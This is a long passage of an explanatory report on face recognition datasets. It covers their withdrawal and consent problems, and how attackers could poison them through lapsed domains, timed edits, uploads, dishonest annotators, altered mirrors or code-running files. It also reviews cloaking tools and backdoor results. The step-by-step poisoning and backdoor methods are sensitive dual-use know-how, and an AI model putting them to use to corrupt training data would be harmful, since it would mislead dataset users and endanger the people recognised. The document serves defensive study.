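The people in MS-Celeb-1M had good reasons to want it withdrawn, since nobody had asked for their consent and many were not celebrities in any ordinary sense. Harvey searched the dataset for journalists and found 798, with 69,219 images. Others were artists, academics and privacy campaigners, including open critics of face recognition. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer whose face was in the dataset, told the Financial Times, "I am in no sense a public person". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suggested to the newspaper that Microsoft's lawyers may have doubted whether European data protection law allowed the company to process the faces. Microsoft said it knew of no such problem.

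A permissive copyright licence doesn't establish consent. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that IBM built a dataset from Creative Commons photographs on Flickr without notifying the people who had posted them.

Withdrawal has some effect. Peng and colleagues quote a student who wrote on Reddit that losing DukeMTMC had stalled a thesis. People in the pictures and reviewers of new papers can also learn from a withdrawal that the curator no longer stands behind the dataset, but only if the curator says so clearly, and few have. The curators of Tiny Images, a general image collection, asked users to stop using it and to delete their copies. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's web page simply disappeared. Stanford University removed Brainwash, which contained footage from a café camera, at the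 request of a co-author of the study it was made for. Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down* describes a University of Colorado dataset of students as only temporarily offline and a set of street footage from Oxford as still available. The Oxford group later withdrew VGGFace2, and the University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020, saying that its challenge had ended.

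Withdrawing a dataset weakens security because it removes the reference copy that users could check theirs against, while other copies stay in use. The curator usually stops maintaining the dataset too, so nobody is responsible for investigating suspicious images, issuing corrections or warning users. Microsoft's withdrawal may have made little difference in this respect if the employee who ran the site had already left.

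A more complete withdrawal better protects the people shown in a dataset, but it also makes any surviving derivatives harder to verify. Peng and colleagues found no remaining source for the original DukeMTMC videos. Its two most popular derivatives were still available, but new users had no original to check them against. The withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M failed to remove the original faces, which are still on a torrent site, so some checking is still possible for that dataset.

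A curator can avoid part of this problem by deleting the images but leaving up a page with the licence, the reason for the withdrawal and a hash of every released file. Peng and colleagues recommend keeping the first two, and a hash doesn't reveal anyone's face. With hashes from Microsoft, anyone could check whether the two large files on Academic Torrents are genuine. The hashes wouldn't help verify MS1MV2 or the models trained on it, because those files didn't come from Microsoft.

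## Can an attacker take over the web addresses a dataset points to?

URL-list datasets such as VGG Face, FaceScrub and PubFig never had a reference copy of the images that users could download. The websites they point to change, even though the lists barely do. The weak point is the domain name, the part of a web address that identifies the site. A site's operator registers the name through a company called a registrar, usually for a year at a time, and if the operator stops paying, anyone else can register it. The new holder then controls what the site returns at every address under that name, including addresses a curator listed a decade ago.

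Carlini and colleagues presented this attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They call it split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later user see different content at the same address.

### From a lapsed domain to a training set

Suppose that in 2014 a fan site hosts 40 photographs of an actor. A curator's software finds them, annotators confirm that they show the right man, and the published dataset lists the 40 addresses under his identity label. In 2019 the site's owner lets the domain lapse. The addresses now return nothing, so anyone who downloads the dataset gets 40 fewer pictures. In 2022 a stranger registers the domain and puts a new picture at each address. A student who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets a full folder again, including 40 pictures that no annotator has checked.

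In symbols, the curator publishes pairs $(u_i, y_i)$ of an address and an identity label. If $x(u,t)$ is the image that address $u$ returns at time $t$, the curator checked $x(u_i,t_i)$ against the label, but the user trains on

$$\bigl(x(u_i,\,t_i'),\; y_i\bigr), \qquad t_i' > t_i.$$

The attack works if somebody can change an image after the dataset's maintainer records its address and before a user downloads it, and the user doesn't notice. A hash of the original file would reveal the change, but only two of the three face datasets supply hashes, and nearly all download programs for those two don't check them. The attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when, because every download returns the new images for as long as the attacker's domain registration lasts.

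Criminals have used lapsed domains against other targets for years. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on websites that load files from elsewhere, describes a campaign reported in 2022 in which attackers registered the old domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. They used it to send card-stealing code to more than 40 online shops that were still loading files from that domain. People who download images from an old list of addresses face much the same risk, because some of the domains may have new owners.

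### What the attacker controls

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who has little skill or money, knows nothing about the dataset beyond its published list, and has no help from the curators or the makers of download software. This attacker can change what some addresses return but can't add or delete addresses on the list or change their labels. The researchers also exclude attackers who break into a working website, pressure its owner or tamper with unencrypted traffic on its way to the user. Those methods could put more addresses at risk, including some whose domains never lapsed.

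Fixed labels restrict an attacker on a face dataset less than one might expect, because the attacker still chooses whose face appears under the label. If the 40 new images all show some other man, training pulls his face toward the actor's centre, just as if somebody had relabelled 40 of his photographs. Using only images, the attacker can also attempt a poison-label backdoor attack, with pictures of assorted strangers who all wear the same trigger, or a clean-label one, with genuine photographs of the actor to which a trigger has been added.

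Fixed labels limit the number of images under each name. In the toy dataset, an attacker who controlled the labels could enlarge person 10's folder from 100 images to 150. A split-view attacker can only replace images already listed under person 10, and only those on domains that have lapsed. If six of the 100 addresses are on such domains, the attacker can replace at most six images. The attacker also can't add an eleventh person.

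Carlini and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could poison a model by controlling only the images. In earlier poisoning experiments on captioned pictures, the attacker could write the captions as well. The team searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for existing captions that suited the attack and belonged to images on domains that could be bought. They replaced those images in their own copy and trained a model on it, and the model then misclassified pictures they had chosen in advance. This model matched images with text and was not a face extractor, so the result is only indirect evidence about faces.

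### Changed pictures with no attacker involved

Even without an attacker, links in an old dataset can start returning the wrong pictures for their labels. *Face Clustering* (2017) describes an attempt to download VGG Face about two years after its release. Of the 2.6 million listed images, 2.2 million were still available, but many were exact duplicates. These typically either carried the wrong person's label or were placeholders, the stock pictures that an image host returns when the original is gone. The researchers removed the duplicates, which left 1.7 million images, nearly a quarter fewer than they had downloaded.

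Some of the mislabelled duplicates probably date from the original web searches rather than later changes, but the published counts don't separate the two. The placeholders are clearer evidence of later changes. In each case, a website had replaced the picture, the download had worked normally, and the new file had been saved in a folder named after a celebrity. The researchers could find the placeholders because the same file kept turning up, so they would have missed replacements that were all different photographs of faces.

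PubFig decayed faster. *Predicting Personal Traits from Facial Images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) used 10,000 of PubFig's images, selected from those still online. *DeepFace* (2017), a face generation project that shares its name with a better-known recognition system, ended up with about 28,000 usable images out of 58,000. It attributes the losses to images that had disappeared or changed, and to a few face positions that were wrong from the start.

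General image collections have the same fault. *LEMoN* (2024) presents a method for finding wrong labels by comparing each image and its caption with similar examples. The method found completely wrong pairs in captioned data, and one cause was that the image had changed after the curator indexed it.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

An attacker can exploit a broken link only if its domain is available to register. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, including the three face datasets, in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names. They did this from data centres in two places in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. This rule excludes sites that were briefly offline, but it also excludes every domain that had lapsed and been registered by someone else before May 2022,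 so the expired share understates how many addresses had already changed owners.

Some expired domains can't be bought at an ordinary price. The team counted a domain as purchasable only if a registrar offered it for sale, and excluded domains held by squatters, who register names to resell them at a profit. They requested prices only for the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. They then ranked the purchasable domains by images per dollar and worked down the ranking until a $1,000 budget ran out.

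| Dataset | Images listed | On expired domains (2022) | Purchasable for $1,000 (prices of July 2023) | The same share in images | Downloads a month (from August 2022) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | about 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 | at least 7 |
| PubFig | about 59,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 | at least 15 |

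The fifth column multiplies the purchasable share by the size of the dataset. With $1,000, an attacker could have bought domains that covered about one in 20 of the images on expired domains for VGG Face and PubFig, and about one in seven for FaceScrub. FaceScrub had a smaller expired share than PubFig but a larger purchasable share, probably because more of its lost images came from a few domains, since a domain with hundreds of listed images may cost no more than a domain with two.

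Because of the same effect, each extra dollar buys fewer images. In an earlier calculation using August 2022 prices, $10,000 bought control of 0.23% of VGG Face, 0.79% of FaceScrub and 0.48% of PubFig. Ten times the budget bought only 30% to 50% more images. Carlini and colleagues found that even less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, about 260 images in VGG Face and about six in PubFig.

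These shares are averages over a whole dataset, but an attacker may care about only one person. Spread evenly over the 2,622 people in VGG Face, 4,400 images would be fewer than two per person, out of about 1,000 each. An even spread is unlikely, because a lapsed fan site could supply a large part of one celebrity's images and none of anyone else's. Counts for each person would describe the risk better, but the published table gives only totals. Experiments with poisoned extractors are needed to determine whether this many images is enough to implant a backdoor.

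### Who was still downloading the lists

An attacker who takes over an address gains nothing if nobody requests the image any more. To measure how often people still requested images, the team bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random. From August 2022 onwards, a simple server logged every request and answered each request for an image with "not found", so anyone downloading the dataset saw only a dead link. Each site's front page had a note about the study and an offer to return the domain if its owner had lost it by accident, but no former owner got in touch.

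The server received about 15 million requests a month. Search engines and other automated programs also visit old addresses, so Carlini and colleagues needed a rule for recognising someone who was downloading a particular dataset. They counted an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, as one download if it met two conditions within some period:

- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including at least one from each of the six.
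- At least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

For CC-3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, only 64 of the 2,401 IP addresses that made requests in a month met both conditions. The results list at least 29 downloads a month for that dataset, so the figures in the table are best read as conservative minimums. The rule also misses anyone who splits a download across several connections.

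Two other signs suggest that the counted visitors were downloading datasets. A plot of requests for another captioned collection shows that many visitors requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so a visitor without the list is unlikely to have followed it. About 77% of the traffic also had the same outdated browser description, which is written into the code of img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading images from such lists.

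In the first six months, the team counted more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets that an attacker could have poisoned, and they later extended the logging to twelve. The minimum monthly downloads for the three face datasets add up to 25. The logs don't distinguish a student doing a course project from a company building a product, or show whether anyone trained a model on the data.

People who already had the images were not at risk. A laboratory that downloaded VGG Face in 2016 still has the 2016 pictures on its disks, whatever has happened to the domains. A lapsed domain also cannot alter MS-Celeb-1M, CASIA-WebFace or VGGFace2 after release, because their curators distributed image files. Split-view poisoning therefore threatens a fairly small part of public face data, which is not the part researchers have used most to train large extractors.

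A local copy downloaded while an attacker controls a domain keeps the poisoned pictures after the attacker gives it up. A derivative dataset made from that copy passes them on without their original addresses. *Face Clustering* merged its VGG Face download with CASIA-WebFace into a training set of 11,326 people. Anyone who received a merged set like this could be using images from a URL-list dataset without knowing it.

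### Older lists are more exposed, with exceptions

Nearly every address on a list works when the curator compiles it. Each year after that, some site owners let their domains expire, and the curator rarely removes those addresses. In 2022, more than a decade after PubFig's first release, 6.48% of its images were on expired domains, compared with 0.09% to 0.24% of the images in three general collections from 2023.

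The pattern has exceptions. COYO-700M, a captioned image collection released in August 2022, had 1.51% of its images on expired domains, more than CC-3M, which was four years older. The team checked COYO-700M on the day it came out and found that $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. The figure for VGG Face was 0.17% after seven years. COYO-700M's curators had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the sites they collected first had lapsed before the release.

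The age of the web pages may matter less than the time since the curator last checked them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) looks up a sample of dead image addresses from CommonPool, another large dataset collected from the web, in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive had records for 21.3% of them. For those, the earliest records were about as old as the ones for addresses that still worked, so older pages didn't seem to fail much more often than newer ones. This is weak evidence about domains, however, because most of the dead addresses had no record and an image can vanish while its domain stays registered.

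Carlini and colleagues found that people request newer datasets more often than older ones, so an attacker must choose between controlling a larger share of an old dataset and reaching more users of a new one. The tendency is loose, however. PubFig is the oldest of the ten datasets, yet it had more downloads than either of the other face datasets, and more than LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion images from 2022. Few people download the billion-image collections whole, and most take a smaller subset that someone else has selected. PubFig may have had more downloads than the other face datasets because its 59,000 images are quick to collect. It is the smallest of the three, and the largest had the fewest downloads.

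### What has changed since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the count for the three face datasets in 2025 or 2026. The purchasable share may have risen because more domains have lapsed, or fallen because other buyers have taken some of those that were available. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, the security company Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 re-registrations of expired domains a day in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of all new registrations. One buyer controls more than 10,000 domains and has spent an estimated $7 million or more on expired names to inherit their visitors and search rankings. A domain held by such a buyer is no longer cheap to buy, but the buyer controls what every dataset user downloads from it, probably without knowing that the dataset exists.

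*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that VGG Face is no longer available from its original source, although people frequently redistribute such datasets. A copy of its address list is as exposed to takeovers as the original was, and probably more so by now, but an archive of the images is safe from any takeover that happened after someone downloaded them.

More recent figures exist for DataComp, a family of general image collections that users also download address by address. *LEMoN* reports that 9.96 million of the 12.8 million images in the smallest version, or 78%, could be downloaded in November 2024. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports success for 76.1% of addresses in a download of about 283 million images. The two samples differ, so the small drop doesn't show a trend. In the 2022 lookups, expired domains held at most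 1.51% of any general collection, which suggests that most links break because a site has removed the picture or blocks automated downloads, not because the domain is for sale.

Researchers still build training sets from lists of web addresses, and they mostly take precautions against missing or damaged files. *Theia* (2026) describes a download of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of photographs of disasters and accidents that its curators published as web addresses. When an address permanently fails, the software replaces it with another from the remaining 1.7 million. The software keeps a file only after confirming that it arrived complete, which guards against partial downloads and error pages disguised as images but would not stop a complete photograph from a domain's new owner.

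## How else could an attacker get images or labels into a dataset?

Buying a lapsed domain affects only people who later download a dataset distributed as a list of URLs. Curators released most of the large face datasets as image files, so an attacker would need another method. The attacker could put pictures online before the curator collects them, work as an annotator, or offer an altered copy of the finished dataset. A dataset file that runs hidden code could do more damage than any of these, because it compromises the computer that opens it.

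### Uploading pictures before collection

In frontrunning poisoning, an outsider changes public content just before a dataset copies it, so that later corrections come too late. Carlini and colleagues studied this on Wikipedia, where anyone can edit an article but volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. An attacker therefore has to time a bad edit to be live when the article is copied. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site, so people who train models on it use the snapshots of all its articles that it publishes on a schedule, twice a month for the English edition. An edit that is live when the snapshot software reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

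The attacker has to predict when the software will reach an article. A snapshot takes nearly a day, but the software goes through the articles in the same order and at a similar pace each time, so past snapshots show roughly when it will reach each one. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict this to within about half an hour, though the true time was itself uncertain by a similar amount. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives volunteers time to revert it. In 18 months of edit records up to June 2022, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, the team estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would enter an English snapshot.

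The researchers calculated this estimate instead of testing it, because they thought it unethical to vandalise articles. It ignores editing limits and bans, which would stop many attackers, and uses the timing that worked best in hindsight, but it allows only one attempt per article. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and estimates for individual editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

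Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order, or delay releasing each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that volunteers revert 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would allow most of it to be removed.

Precise timing matters much less for face datasets. The curators of VGGFace2 and WebFace260M did not collect images on a public schedule, but an attacker wouldn't have needed one. Nobody checks Flickr or a fan site for wrong faces the way volunteers check Wikipedia, so a picture could stay there for years until a curator's software downloaded it. The copied data is just as permanent, because the files in the dataset don't change if a website later corrects a caption or a user deletes a photograph.

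An attacker who targets a dataset built from search results can guess the names fairly easily because curators take them from public lists, but getting pictures selected is hard. It is much harder to get pictures into the results for a film star's name, which already brings up thousands of photographs, than for an obscure person's. Under WebFace260M's largest-group rule, a dozen pictures of one wrong person might be the largest group in a folder of 25 but probably not in a folder of 200. This follows from the published procedure, but nobody appears to have tested it, and the search engine might never show the pictures.

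To get images into MegaFace, an attacker would have had to upload them to Flickr under a suitable licence before Yahoo compiled its collection, without knowing that anyone would later use them for face recognition. No equivalent of the 6.5% figure seems to exist for search results or Flickr.

### Cloaking as poisoning by upload

The best-studied form of poisoning by upload is cloaking, which people use to protect themselves. They control every pixel of the photographs they post, but they can't choose which network a company uses on those photographs.

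One family of methods targets training directly. Normally, a network can lower its loss only by learning what distinguishes one face from another. An unlearnable example is a photograph with a faint added pattern that gives the network an easier way to get the label right. To find the pattern, the protector solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

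where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its identity label and $\delta_i$ the added pattern. The protector trains a stand-in network $f_\theta$ and adjusts the patterns in turn, both to make the loss $L$ as small as possible. The limit $\epsilon$, often 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, keeps the pattern faint. A network trained on the results learns the patterns instead of the faces, and fails on a clean photograph because the pattern is missing.

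Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, found that the patterns can be very simple. They took patterns that four existing methods had made for a standard set of small images in ten categories, and tested whether a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, could identify each pattern's category. It got more than 90% right for every method, but only 49.9% on the clean images. The team then generated simple patterns without a stand-in network, and these worked about as well as the best existing ones.

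Yu and colleagues altered the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace. A network trained on the dataset then correctly identified those 50 people in only 13.6% of their unaltered test photographs, compared with over 80% for everyone else. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) had lowered accuracy to 8% in a similar test by adding patterns that an already trained network associates with the wrong person. They list accuracies of 16% for the original unlearnable examples and 86% for clean photographs.

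This damage would barely change an overall accuracy score. If all 10,575 people had the same number of test photographs, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 13.6% for 50 of them would lower the average by about 0.3 percentage points.

These results have two major limitations. The tests were closed-set, so they show that the network couldn't name the protected people, but not whether it would still produce usable embeddings of their faces if used as a feature extractor. The researchers also altered every training photograph of each protected person. In their small-image tests, Yu and colleagues altered every image in one of the ten categories, and accuracy on that category fell to 2.7%. When they altered a random half of the images across all categories, overall accuracy was still 92.9%. A private person who posts all their own pictures might be able to alter every one, but an outsider targeting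 a celebrity almost certainly couldn't, since other people have posted hundreds of unaltered photographs.

### Tests of Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes and LowKey are the best-known cloaking tools, and Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Both change a photograph slightly so that several known extractors produce a misleading embedding, in the hope that unknown extractors will do the same.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on FaceScrub's photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they treated that person as the tool's user, cloaked 70% of the person's photographs to represent those the user had posted, and kept the rest unaltered for testing. The system computed embeddings with a ready-made extractor and gave each test photograph the name of its nearest neighbour. The cloaked photographs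 were therefore in the gallery, the more favourable place for cloaking, and not in the extractor's training data.

Against an ordinary extractor trained on CASIA-WebFace, the tools worked. The system misidentified cloaked people in 55% to 77% of test photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The results for other extractors depended heavily on which ones the tool's makers had in mind:

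| Tool | Extractors it fooled | Extractors it did not fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | The CASIA-WebFace extractor it targeted | All the others tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Its new target, trained on MS-Celeb-1M, with 100% errors, and several older ones | MagFace (March 2021) and an adapted version of CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the standard face extractors, including MagFace | The adapted version of CLIP |

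CLIP is a general model from OpenAI that matches images with text, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained it further on faces. A company that had collected pictures cloaked with LowKey could have defeated the tool by switching to this version of CLIP, even without knowing the pictures were cloaked.

A company that does know can act sooner. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so the researchers ran them on photographs of half the FaceScrub celebrities and trained an extractor to treat the cloaked and clean versions as the same person. With this extractor, the error rate for cloaked people was no higher than for anyone else, including people whose pictures it had not trained on. A separate network, trained on pictures of 25 people, detected cloaked photographs of 20 others with 99.8% precision and recall.

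### Why the trainer moves last

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that better tools can't solve this problem. They describe cloaking as a repeated game in which users post pictures with the best cloak available and the company stores them. Users can improve the cloak for later pictures, but they can't change the copies the company already has. If the company later finds an extractor that resists an older cloak, it can build its gallery from the pictures that used that cloak. Faces change slowly enough for those pictures to remain useful for years. A cloak therefore has to defeat every future extractor.

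Their experiments support this. When half of a person's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the error rate for the extractor that the new version targets fell from 100% to 6%. A single unaltered picture online also greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have several. With another tool, FoggySight, users post decoy pictures to protect other people, but a company can avoid the decoys by using only photographs from before the first cloaking tools appeared. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal protection rather than software.

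The tests made the company's job easier by using tidy datasets and only one cloaked person at a time, but harder by counting only the first match, when the police might look through 50 matches. The argument about who moves last doesn't depend on these details or on any one tool, so a better cloak wouldn't overturn it.

### A poison the trainer doesn't know about

This argument is less reassuring for a company whose training data has been poisoned by a criminal. Adaptive training and the detector both relied on examples made with the tool that altered the images, and a criminal has no reason to publish theirs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a cloak with a secret random element for each user might defeat adaptive training, although nobody had built one and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waits.

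Waiting for newer networks helps against Fawkes and LowKey because they exploit weaknesses of particular networks, which newer ones may not share. A backdoor triggered by a visible object needs only a network that can learn to notice the object, and there is no obvious reason why a better network would be worse at that.

Someone who cloaks their photographs has to stay unrecognised for years by every company that holds the pictures, and one forgotten clean photograph can ruin the effort. A backdoor attacker needs only one vulnerable system for as long as the break-in takes, and clean photographs of other people don't interfere with the attack. Neither can change a picture after a curator has copied it, but the attacker's inability to do so helps a company only if something makes it suspicious enough to retrain its model.

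### Cloaking tools since 2025

Recent work has also shown that the cropping and resizing done before recognition can destroy a faint pattern, including one in a maliciously uploaded image.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Unlearnable Faces*, tested unlearnable examples by pasting faces from CASIA-WebFace onto background scenes, adding protective patterns, and training a network on the cropped and resized faces. In a test with 50 people, the network correctly identified 71.1% of clean test photographs after training on unprotected pictures. After training on pictures with an ordinary pattern spread over the whole scene, it identified 70.3%, so almost no protection remained. Confining the pattern to the face reduced accuracy to 25.4%.

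Their own method, LPID, includes the cropping and resizing in the calculation. In the formula above, it replaces $x_i+\delta_i$ with $T(x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i)$, where $m_i$ restricts the pattern to the face and $T$ stands for the crop and resize. Resizing mostly removes fine detail, so the calculation favours coarser patterns that survive it. This lowered accuracy to 2.3%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. However, Oh and colleagues assume that a company trains a network from scratch on a small group of people. A company that starts with a good extractor, as in the FaceScrub tests, may not need to learn anything from the protected pictures.

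Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found a similar problem in tools that aim to prevent a match. They examined 13 methods from 2021 to 2026, and among those whose evaluation they could read, none published after 2021 aligned the face before testing. When they put the same protected files through a realistic sequence of detection, alignment and cropping, the success rate of one standard method fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The rate for a method they had developed earlier fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. The losses were much larger for both methods on three newer extractors. Including alignment when making the pattern recovered most of the protection. LowKey included this step in 2021, but later researchers dropped it.

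Other new tools aim to make cloaks easier to use or harder to remove. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, which generates synthetic variations of one photograph and uses them to make a single mask for all of a person's pictures. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a cloak trained against a network that tries to restore the original photograph. This training partly addresses the problem of a company that adapts to cloaks, but it can't cover restoration methods invented after the picture is online, so the person posting the picture still has the disadvantage of moving first.

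### Dishonest annotators and contributors

In most face projects, annotators decide whether a picture belongs in a person's folder, so a dishonest annotator could accept pictures of the wrong person or reject correct ones without having to post anything. The errors would remain until somebody cleaned the dataset again.

The usual protection against dishonest workers is to ask several people about each picture. Suppose 10% of workers are dishonest, all want the same wrong answer, and software assigns them at random. With three workers per picture and a majority vote, the dishonest ones win about 2.8% of the time. With six workers and at least four votes needed, they win about 0.13% of the time. These figures don't hold if one person runs many accounts or if workers can choose which pictures they see.

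*UMDFaces* (2016), which presents a face dataset of that name, describes a more careful scheme. Six annotators looked at each batch of 40 cropped faces and marked those that didn't show the right person. The curators mixed in test images, which they called "salt", and gave each annotator a weight that depended on how many of these the annotator caught. For each face, they took the three annotators with the highest weights and normally computed

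$$s=\frac{w_1v_1+w_2v_2+w_3v_3}{w_1+w_2+w_3}$$

where $w$ is an annotator's weight and $v$ is 1 if that annotator marked the face as wrong and 0 otherwise. They kept the face only if $s$ was below 0.3. With three equal weights, a single objection gives a score of 0.33 and removes the picture. A dishonest annotator could therefore delete good pictures fairly easily but would need both colleagues to miss a wrong one in order to keep it.

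As an exception for weak groups, the scheme used only the best annotator's vote if the two lower weights added up to 0.8 or less and the highest was above 0.6. Test images reveal people who click at random, but somebody who works carefully on everything except a few chosen pictures would score well on the test images. If most of the other five annotators in a batch were careless, that person's vote could be the only one that counted.

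Careless annotators are common enough to matter. *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise* (2018) compares several ways of asking annotators to clean face data. Annotators made mistakes when answering simple yes-or-no questions, especially after long sessions. They concentrated better when they had to find the right face and draw a box around it, or pick it out from among similar faces.

Most research on deliberately false labels concerns subjects other than faces. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) tests methods of combining labels as the share of workers who answer randomly or maliciously rises, using 20 expert labels as a check. Expert labels can expose a worker who is usually wrong, but are less likely to expose one who lies about five pictures in 10,000. No published experiment appears to have poisoned a face dataset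 through its annotators.

Redundant checking is even less effective against a dishonest contributor whom the curator has recruited to submit photographs. If a contributor wears the same unusual glasses in every picture, six honest annotators will all correctly confirm that the pictures show the right person. But the curator knows who sent the pictures and can later remove everything from that person, which curators of web datasets can seldom do.

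### Altered copies

An attacker who publishes a copy of an existing dataset controls every image and label in that copy. Carlini and colleagues criticize the vast number of poisoning studies that assume an attacker can change the training data. Publishing an altered copy comes closest to giving an attacker that ability, and it matters for face recognition because many people get their data from mirrors and repackaged archives.

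An attacker who repackages an archive can choose any poisoning rate, alter all the pictures of one person, or move images between folders. Repackaging also avoids the problem that Oh and colleagues found with faint patterns. The archived images are often already aligned and cropped, so the attacker can add the pattern afterwards, and the user's software may make few further changes before feeding the images to the network.

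*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (2021) illustrates what someone with complete control over a dataset can do. The researchers altered the training images in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using 8,806 people for training and another 1,000 for testing. A feature extractor trained on the altered version lost at least 36% in identification accuracy and up to 35% in verification accuracy. The researchers wanted to let a company release pictures that competitors couldn't train on. A criminal would probably avoid such a large loss, because users would notice it and try another copy. A backdoor that doesn't affect normal accuracy would suit a criminal much better.

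The attacker's main difficulty is persuading people to download the altered copy instead of another. A familiar dataset name and a working link may be enough when the original has disappeared. Breaking into the curator's own account would remove this difficulty. Carlini and colleagues point out that a compromised maintainer could give different users different versions, which nobody would notice unless the users compared their files.

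Taking down the mirror doesn't repair copies already downloaded, or the datasets and models made from them. Researchers routinely train on data they have altered themselves, so the technical part of this route is well established. There appears to be no published case of a tampered face dataset spreading through a mirror.

### Files that run code

Some datasets include code as well as images and labels. Until 2025, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a loading script, a short Python program that downloaded the files and arranged them for training. The site's datasets library ran this program on the user's computer, though later versions did so only with the user's permission. Hugging Face removed support for such scripts in version 4.0 of the library, released in July 2025. The change doesn't protect people who still use an older version or who run a preparation script from a code repository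 by hand.

Some data formats carry the same risk without a visible script. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run commands when a program opens the file, and Python's documentation warns against opening such files from untrusted sources. Even an ordinary image file could in principle exploit a fault in the software that displays it. Goldblum and colleagues mention an anonymous report of "potential" malware in files from ImageNet, a large general image collection, but it is unclear whether the files could harm anyone.

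Malicious code would let an attacker do far more than poisoned images would, such as steal passwords, alter other datasets on the same machine, or replace a finished model. Retraining on clean photographs wouldn't help while the code was still running. Malicious code also requires different defences, which come from ordinary computer security: file formats that can't run commands, malware scanners, and isolated machines for opening unfamiliar files.

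### The routes compared

| Route | What the attacker must control | How long the change lasts | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-view poisoning | A lapsed domain on a dataset's address list; images but not labels | While the attacker holds the domain, and permanently in copies downloaded during that time | Domains were for sale and people still downloaded the lists in 2022; Carlini and colleagues poisoned only their own copy |
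| Frontrunning poisoning | A public page for a short time before a snapshot | Permanently in that snapshot | Estimated at 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia; no real edits, and no figure for faces |
| Upload before collection | Pictures, and indirectly labels, on a site the curator will use | As long as the dataset circulates, if the curator releases image files | Plausible from curators' procedures; apparently untested on a real face collection |
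| Cloaking | One's own posted photographs, ideally all of them | The pictures stay altered, but the protection ends when a company finds an extractor that resists it | Works against some extractors in tests; Radiya-Dixit and colleagues defeated Fawkes and LowKey |
| Dishonest annotator | Enough votes to outweigh honest colleagues; labels but not images | Until somebody cleans the dataset again | Studied for other kinds of labels; apparently not for face identities |
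| Dishonest contributor | The submitted photographs and the claim about whom they show | Until the curator removes that person's pictures | No demonstration found for a face dataset |
| Altered copy | A mirror, archive or curator's account; all images and labels | As long as the copy, its derivatives or models trained on them remain in use | Training on altered data works in experiments; no published case of a tampered face mirror found |
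| File that runs code | A file or script that the user opens | Until somebody cleans the computer and replaces affected files | A known risk of some file formats; only an anonymous report of potential malware in ImageNet |

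## What can poisoned images make a face recognition system do, and how many does it take?

Altered pictures in a dataset affect a face recognition system only if its network learns the hidden behaviour from them, keeps it while learning everything else, and still shows it when someone walks up to a camera. Researchers have tested this on faces since 2017, but the task in the early experiments was easier than it would be with a modern system.

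In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked closed-set recognition. About 50 poisoned images were enough to make a system give the attacker's chosen name in over 90% of attempts when a person showed the trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) photographed ten volunteers with real objects that served as triggers. They found that such attacks can work very well, though success depends heavily on where the object sits on the face.

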